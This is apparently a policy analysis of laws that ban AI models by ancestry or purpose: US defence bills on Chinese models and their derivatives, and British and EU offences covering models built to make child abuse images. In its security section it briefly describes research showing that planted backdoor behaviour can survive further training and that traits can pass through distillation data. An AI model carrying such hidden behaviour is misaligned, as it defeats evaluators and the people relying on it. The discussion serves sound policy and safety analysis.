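Export controls limit what leaves the United States. Since DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, members of Congress have also tried to restrict the use of Chinese models and of models made from them. These restrictions cover a model because of its ancestry, which is a fact about how somebody made it. They resemble artifact rules in that they apply to whoever buys or runs the finished model, regardless of where it was trained.

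### The bans already in force

The main federal ban is section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, the yearly law that sets military policy. Under AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, the Pentagon had 30 days to remove from its systems any AI "or successor artificial intelligence" developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind it. Contractors may not use such AI to perform Pentagon contracts. The Secretary of Defense can grant waivers for purposes such as research, security testing and counterterrorism.

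For other developers based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, the secretary only had to "consider" guidance excluding AI that poses a risk to national security. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes section 1532 as a ban on AI from all four countries, which is broader than the text. The law firm adds that section 6604 gives the Director of National Intelligence a similar instruction.

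Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek's app from state government devices early in 2025. Those orders restrict public employees at work but not companies or other residents.

No general federal ban stops a private American company from downloading Alibaba's Qwen. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported in October that the government was relying on procurement bans, technical defences and domestic competition. The government had not put developers on the Entity List, its export blacklist, over accusations that they distilled American models. A listing restricts exports to a company, so it would not in itself stop Americans from downloading that company's weights.

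### Section 1651 and the other bills

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a much broader ban in its defence bill for fiscal 2027, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). Section 1651 would add ten companies to the list: Baidu, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), Moonshot AI, 01.AI, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, ByteDance and Xiaomi. The secretary would have to issue the guidance that is now optional, and contractors would have to comply 90 days later.

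Section 1651 would also cover derivative models, defined as those whose weights, parameters or "training outputs" come "in whole or in material part" from another model. It lists fine-tuning, quantization (compression by storing each number with fewer bits), distillation and merging as examples. The present law doesn't make clear whether an American company's fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-R1 still counts as AI "developed by" DeepSeek. Under section 1651, that version would clearly fall under the ban, and so would R1 1776, Perplexity's version of the model, even though Perplexity made it to remove the Chinese censorship.

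A less obvious clause would define "covered artificial intelligence company" to include any entity that provides models derived from those of a Chinese developer. An American start-up that sells one fine-tuned version of Qwen would therefore qualify. After finding a risk to national security, the secretary could also exclude the start-up's other models, even those it had trained from scratch.

The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill from October 2026 (H.R. 10670), would extend coverage one step further, to software built on covered models. Any such rule has to specify whether it covers a program when a Chinese model only helped write its code. The finished program may contain no model at all and may not show which model helped.

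Earlier bills took two other approaches. According to MeriTalk, the No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would stop all federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies tied to foreign adversaries without first getting approval from Congress and the White House budget office. Senator Josh Hawley's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* would ban imports of AI developed in China. Weights files arrive as ordinary internet traffic, so they don't pass through the customs officers at ports who enforce import bans on physical goods.

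None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Williams (2026) reports in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* that the House passed its own defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the Senate version by its bill number. Section 1651 has the best prospects because Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, usually in December, but negotiators could still change or drop the section. Any stand-alone bill that has not passed will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

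### Selling a fine-tuned GLM-5 to the Army

Suppose a firm in Denver downloads GLM-5 and fine-tunes it on aircraft maintenance manuals. It compresses the result from 16 bits per number to 4, which shrinks the file from about 1,490 gigabytes to about 370. It then sells the Army an application that uses the model to answer mechanics' questions. The application runs entirely on the Army's own servers and sends nothing to Z.ai.

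Under the present act, the outright ban doesn't apply, because neither DeepSeek nor High Flyer developed GLM-5. The sale is lawful unless the secretary has issued guidance that excludes the model. Under section 1651, the sale would be unlawful regardless of how well the application worked or how safe it proved in tests. If the buyer were the Department of Agriculture, neither version would apply, since both cover only the Pentagon and its contractors. The No Adversarial AI Act would cover agencies such as the Department of Agriculture.

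This firm knows where its model came from, but a firm that bought a renamed base model from a supplier in Austin might not. The contractor ban has no exception for firms that didn't know, so a careful buyer would want a written guarantee from its supplier and a chance to examine the model file.

Section 1652 of the same Senate bill would require contractors to submit a machine-readable "functional bill of materials" before winning or renewing a contract for anything that uses AI. The document would list each model's supplier, origin and "lineage", and each training dataset's creator and country of origin. Contractors would have to be able to deliver an updated version within 48 hours of a request. The EU enforces its labels on refined soybean oil in much the same way, through records that each seller passes to the next.

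One dishonest company in the chain can make such records unreliable. The data requirements could also cause trouble for purely American products, because a contractor that builds on another company's closed model seldom knows what data that model was trained on. The original developer would have to disclose this, or the Pentagon would have to accept a vague answer.

If the Army doubted the Denver firm's paperwork, it could compare the model's weights with GLM-5's. Rounding the weights should do little to hide the resemblance that remains after fine-tuning. The comparison would be harder if the firm hosted the application and the Army saw only its answers, so the contract would need to give the Army the right to inspect the weights file. A contractor who knowingly submitted a false bill of materials to win the work could face triple damages under the False Claims Act.

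### How much of a parent is a "material part"

The Denver case is easy because nearly everything in the model came from Z.ai. Other cases are harder, and those the definition covers least clearly also have the weakest evidence.

| What an American firm does with GLM-5 | Derivative under section 1651? | Who could prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Compresses it | yes | anyone with both files |
| Fine-tunes it | yes, in almost any ordinary case | anyone with both files |
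| Trains its own model on GLM-5's answers | yes, if they made a "material" contribution | mainly the firm, from its records |
| Has GLM-5 grade its own model's answers during training | unclear | mainly the firm, from its records |
| Copies the published design and trains from random numbers | probably not | anyone with both files can show that the weights are unrelated |

Rules based on ancestry can usually handle merged models, because simple averaging seldom works unless both models started from the same base. A firm might average two models, giving a 10% share to one based on Qwen, and argue that a tenth is not material. If the merged model works well, though, the other model probably descends from Qwen too.

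Distillation is the main problem for rules that follow a model's ancestry. Suppose a firm trains a model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, of which 3 billion are worked solutions that GLM-5 wrote. Those solutions are only 0.02% of the data, but they can contribute far more to the model's reasoning than their share suggests. In January 2025 DeepSeek turned existing Qwen and Llama models into much stronger reasoners with only about 800,000 examples. A test based on the share of tokens would exempt the firm's model, but one based on the abilities it gained might not. Applying the second test properly would mean training the model again without the 3 billion tokens and comparing the two versions, which almost nobody would pay for.

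A firm may also distil a model unintentionally, because public datasets and the web contain text from many chatbots, often unlabelled. Section 1651 sets no minimum amount and no limit on the number of model generations, so a model three steps removed from Qwen would still fall under it if a material part of Qwen remained.

The EU's one-third rule for modified models depends on how much compute the modifier added, while section 1651 depends on how much of the parent model remains. If the Denver firm used 40% as much compute as the original training, the EU would normally hold it responsible for the new version, but the Pentagon would probably still treat that version as Chinese.

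The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, some Chinese models are also derivatives of American ones under the bill's definition. American ancestry would not exempt them, because the bill applies to any model with at least one covered ancestor.

### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

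People who use DeepSeek's app send their data to the company, unlike people who run a downloaded model on their own computers. On 30 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. According to its privacy policy at the time, DeepSeek kept personal data on servers in China. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

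The Italian authority could identify a clear harm, and companies within its reach controlled the main ways of getting the app. Neither is true of the weights. DeepSeek receives no data when a company in Milan runs them on its own server, so the argument for the Italian order can't justify a ban on using the weights locally.

The American defence act treats the app and the weights alike, since it covers any AI that DeepSeek developed. Covering the weights needs a different justification, based on how the model behaves. A locally run model can still leak data if it works as an agent with internet access and somebody hijacks it, or if the download includes other software that sends data out. Disconnecting the server from the internet prevents both kinds of leak, but it does not prevent bad advice or flawed code.

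A ban on an app is also easier to enforce than a ban on private use of weights. A government can find an app through the stores and network operators that carry it, but to find weights it would have to search people's computers. A procurement ban still works after open release because it binds the buyer. Moving the training to another country makes little difference either, since Alibaba's models would fall under section 1651 wherever Alibaba trained them. The ban is more likely to miss a new company. Engineers who left Moonshot, started a company in Singapore and trained a model from scratch would escape the ban unless their company was under Chinese control or on one of the government's blacklists.

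### The security case

The House report compares Chinese models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to spend billions to replace it. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. It calls the models' distribution a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, and says the stage of charging for them has begun.

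The comparison with telephone equipment holds for dependence but is weaker on control and cost. A supplier can keep updating a telephone network's equipment after installing it, but a downloaded weights file doesn't change unless its owner changes it. A company can also usually replace one language model with another in weeks, without having to replace equipment on towers.

A stronger argument is that tests can't rule out hidden behaviour. The House report warns that Chinese models may differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations miss, and Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* showed that a planted behaviour can survive further training. The chance that a flaw in the parent model could persist in fine-tuned and compressed versions is a good reason for a military ban to cover them.

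It is a weaker reason to cover distillation. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a model that had been given a liking for owls write number sequences, and a second model trained on those sequences came to like owls too. This happened only when the two models had the same base or closely matched ones. A firm's own model trained on GLM-5's solutions could still copy visible mistakes, such as insecure code, but it is less likely to inherit a trait that doesn't appear in the text.

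### The case against, and the milder options

For businesses, the main objection is cost. Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Qwen, and start-ups such as Lindy and Floxy have saved a lot of money by switching to DeepSeek's models. The House report concedes that the United States has no open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market demands. If Congress banned Chinese models across the economy now, many of these companies would have to pay several times as much or go without.

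Researchers worry that a broad import ban could disrupt their work. Many experiments on how language models learn use Qwen, because Alibaba publishes it in many sizes and anyone can examine or retrain it, unlike closed American models. A ban could also stop independent experts from looking for the flaws that supporters of a ban warn about. The defence act's waivers for research and testing reduce the problem inside the Pentagon. A university without a Pentagon contract needs no waiver now, but it would need an exemption under an import ban.

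These objections are much weaker against section 1651, because the Pentagon can afford other models and faces unusually high stakes. Senator Tom Cotton also wants tighter limits on contractors, according to IANS's *US senator warns against Chinese AI models* (2026). How strict such limits should be depends on whether they cover only a contractor's work for the Pentagon, as section 1532 does, or everything the company does.

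For the rest of the economy, officials have been looking at persuasion. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that in November the administration was considering a rule requiring companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* adds that the rule would apply to companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash.

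Disclosure would cost far less than a ban and would give the government some of the information it lacks. But the rule would still have to define a Chinese model. Airbnb can easily say that it uses Qwen, while a company that rents a customer service agent from an American supplier may not know which model the supplier built it from.

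## Bans on models made to produce child abuse images

The American bills restrict a model because of who made it or what it descends from. Britain bans one kind of model whoever made it. Under Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it is an offence to make, possess or supply a tool meant to produce sexual images of children. To convict someone, a prosecutor doesn't need to know how much computation went into the tool or which country it came from.

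The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British charity that looks for child abuse images online, found more AI-made ones in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Making or possessing these images was already a crime. The new offence lets the police act against a model built to produce them before anyone has used it.

### The British offence

The offence for England and Wales is in a new section 46A of the Sexual Offences Act 2003. It applies to a "CSA image-generator", meaning a thing "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child sexual abuse (CSA) images. "Thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so the definition covers a weights file, an app built on one, and a website that runs the model for customers.

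CSA images include photographs, realistic imitations of photographs, and some non-photographic images, such as drawings. Northern Ireland's version of the offence covers the same images, but Scotland's leaves out the non-photographic ones.

It is a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply such a generator. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that the accused meant to produce any images. People charged with possession or supply have a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the generator was. That defence isn't available to people charged with making or adapting one, presumably because they would know what they had designed it to do.

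| Defence, which the accused must prove | Charges it answers |
|---|---|
| Somebody sent the thing unasked, and the accused did not keep it for an unreasonable time | possession |
| The accused did not know, or have cause to suspect, what it was | possession, supply, offering to supply |
| The accused acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings, anywhere in the world | all |
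| The accused belonged to an intelligence agency and was carrying out its functions | all |
| The accused worked for or assisted Ofcom, the communications regulator, in its online safety work | all |

The maximum penalty is five years in prison, a fine or both. An offender sentenced to at least 12 months goes on the sex offenders' register. If a company commits the offence, any director who agreed to it or knowingly let it happen is guilty too.

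None of these defences clearly covers a developer or researcher who wants to test a model's safety. Testing was already difficult, because a developer who checks whether an ordinary image model can produce such pictures may commit a crime if it does. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), from the technology department DSIT, announced a change to let authorised testers, such as AI developers and child protection charities, examine models. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, the Secretary of State can permit relevant organisations to possess generators for testing. By contrast, CAISI needed no such permission to download GLM-5.2 and test its hacking skills.

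The offence was not in force in late August 2026, and it is unclear whether it has started since. Under section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the Secretary of State chooses the start date for England and Wales, while the Scottish government and Northern Ireland's justice department choose their own. Ministers have been bringing the Act into force in stages, but they do not seem to have announced a date for this part. Nobody appears to have been charged under it.

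The offence can't apply to anything people did before it comes into force. But possession continues for as long as someone has the file, so anyone who still has it on that date will be committing the offence.

### Why relocation doesn't help

Suppose someone trains such a model in a country with no law against it and publishes the weights. A man who downloads them in Leeds still commits an offence, because the law bans possessing a file made for this purpose and he possesses it in England. British police need no help from the country where the model was trained.

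The British offence applies to the man in Leeds, to a friend he sends the file to and to anyone the friend passes it on to. If one of them compresses or renames the file, it was still made for the prohibited purpose, so nobody has to work out how much of the original remains. By contrast, an EU recall binds only a model's provider, and an American deletion order doesn't bind strangers who have already downloaded the weights.

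The law also covers some conduct abroad. A British citizen or company that makes a generator in another country is as guilty as if they had made it in England, even if making it is legal in that country. Other UK residents are guilty only if the act is also a crime where they did it. The law does not apply to a foreign developer who has no connection with Britain and supplies nobody there, but it does apply to anyone in Britain who gets a copy.

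Even this offence depends on the model's history, because somebody must have made or adapted the model for the prohibited purpose. Illegal images in the training data are not enough on their own. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 1,000 confirmed child abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset of billions of links to pictures. Stability AI had used parts of that dataset to train Stable Diffusion. Possessing those images was illegal, but their presence among billions of others doesn't show that Stability AI made Stable Diffusion to produce more of them.

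### The EU's ban on suppliers

The EU has instead banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Parliament pressed for the ban after Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of sexualised pictures of real people, including children, around the start of 2026. Parliament and the member states announced a deal in May to include the ban in the AI Omnibus, the law amending the AI Act, and it has applied since 2 December 2026.

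The deal prohibits supplying a system for making child abuse images, supplying one without reasonable measures to prevent such images, and using a system to make them. The second prohibition goes well beyond the British offence, since it can cover a general-purpose image generator whose developer never intended this use but did too little to stop it.

| | British offence | EU ban |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | things made or adapted to create the images | systems meant to create them, or supplied without reasonable measures to prevent them |
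| Whom it binds | anyone | suppliers and professional users |
| Private possession | a crime | not covered |
| Maximum penalty | five years in prison | €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide turnover if higher |

The ban applies wherever the developer trained the model, as long as the model is supplied or used in the EU. It doesn't cover a private person who merely holds the weights, because possession isn't a banned act and private users remain exempt. A man in Lyon who has the same file as the man in Leeds doesn't breach the AI Act, though French criminal law still applies to any images he makes.

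The AI Act may also not cover people who share weights as a hobby. It applies to supply in the course of a commercial activity, which is hard to argue when an anonymous person posts a file on a forum. The prohibitions also apply to AI systems rather than models, and under the Act a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. A court might treat the weights and the software published with them as a system, but the wording is ambiguous.

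The duty to take reasonable measures is harder for open-weight developers to meet. A company that hosts an image generator can screen requests and pictures, but people who download a model's weights can run it without those filters. If regulators expect measures that still work after the weights are published, developers will have to take them during training, starting with the choice of data. The EU's ban on a product would then also regulate how developers train their models.

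A criminal offence of possession would fit better in the EU's directive on child sexual abuse, which tells member states what to criminalise. In June 2025 the European Parliament voted for a revision that would make it a crime to use AI systems designed or adapted mainly for such abuse. In 2026 the IWF was still urging the EU to act.

### Sites that host model files

A site such as Hugging Face stores huge numbers of models uploaded by users, so it could possess and supply a banned one without knowing. The British Act protects a site if it did not know what the file was when the user uploaded it and promptly removes or blocks access to the file on finding out. The protection does not apply if the user was acting under the site's authority or control. The Act separately exempts companies that only carry internet traffic or make temporary copies to speed it up.

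The rule for sites is more lenient than the rule for individuals, who have to prove that they had no cause to suspect a file was banned. A site with vague grounds for suspicion stays protected until it actually knows that a file is banned. The offence therefore gives sites a strong reason to deal with reports but little reason to search for banned files themselves.

Section 77 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates a separate offence of running, maintaining or moderating an internet service with the intention of facilitating child sexual exploitation and abuse, which would cover a site whose operators want people to share such material. The maximum sentence is ten years, twice that for possessing a generator. Section 77 was not in force in late August either.

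Other rules require some sites to search for illegal images. On 16 November 2026 the government announced new Ofcom codes that make pornography sites use hash matching, which compares content with a database of known illegal material. Services must also remove users who share child abuse material and keep them from returning, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026). The announcement doesn't mention model files.

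Hash matching would work less well for models than for images. It could find an exact copy of a file that the police had already identified, but not a new or altered model. Statistical tests that show whether two sets of weights are related wouldn't be enough to identify a banned model, because it may share a base model with thousands of harmless ones. A site also can't safely test a suspicious model by running it, because that could produce illegal images. Moderators therefore have to rely mainly on the uploader's description, the file's name and reports from users or the police.

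### Finding a file on a private disk

When someone runs a model on a home computer, no company receives the requests and could report them. The police will probably find most generators on devices they have seized for another reason, often because the owner was sharing images. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* explains that the Act gives customs officers a new power at the border to require people to unlock their devices if the officers reasonably suspect them of carrying digital child abuse material. Refusing is an offence. But most weights files enter the country over the internet rather than on a traveller's device.

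Even when the police have the file, its purpose may not be obvious from the weights. Investigators can run the model, and the Act's defence for investigating crime protects them if they have to possess it. They can also check where the owner got the file, what its publisher called it and what the owner wrote about it. This evidence should be enough when somebody advertised the model for the prohibited purpose, but the purpose will be harder to prove when the file has an innocent name and the owner says it was an ordinary image model.

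A ban on possessing these models can work even if the police never find most of the people who break it. It gives the police grounds to act when they do find a model, and it makes selling or openly sharing one much riskier. It won't remove every copy from private disks, just as the much older ban on possessing the images hasn't removed every image.

### Why the design is hard to extend

The British offence can be so strict because no business depends on such a tool and hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to own one. The defences and testing permits provide for the few who do. The general-purpose models that worry governments most are different, because many people have legitimate reasons to own them and businesses depend on them.

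GLM-5.3 can help people build cyberattacks, but Z.ai didn't make it only for that. A hospital's security team can use the same ability to find faults in its own software before criminals do, and other customers use the model for ordinary programming. A ban on models "made or adapted for" hacking would therefore not cover GLM-5.3. If Parliament instead banned possession of every model capable of serious hacking, the hospital's staff would commit a crime by possessing it.

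Under British law, criminal liability for hacking tools depends on what the person intends. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to make or supply a tool intending it to be used for hacking, or to supply one believing that such use is likely. Obtaining a tool is a crime if the person plans to use it for hacking or to supply it to others who will. Possession alone is not a crime, because security professionals need the same tools as criminals. A similar offence for AI models would apply wherever the model came from, but prosecutors would have to prove each holder's intentions, and the model would stay in circulation.

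Parliament was more cautious about banning tools that make fake nude pictures of adults. Section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, *Purported intimate image generators*, makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply them, but not merely to possess them. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on the offence.

A legislature could instead ban possession of models that score above a certain level on a test of dangerous abilities. But scores shift with the test set-up, as CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 showed. People also need to be able to tell whether they are committing a crime, and few could run such a test. A published list of banned models would be clearer, like the schedules of illegal drugs, but the government would have to keep adding derivatives to it, and ordinary users would have to delete models they had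 downloaded lawfully.

Some countries also protect what people keep at home. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of privately possessing obscene AI-generated images of children, relying on a 1969 Supreme Court decision about obscene material in the home. The government appealed the dismissal, and other charges against the man, including producing the images, went ahead. If American courts protect even some of those images at home, a ban on keeping a general-purpose model there would probably face a stronger legal challenge.
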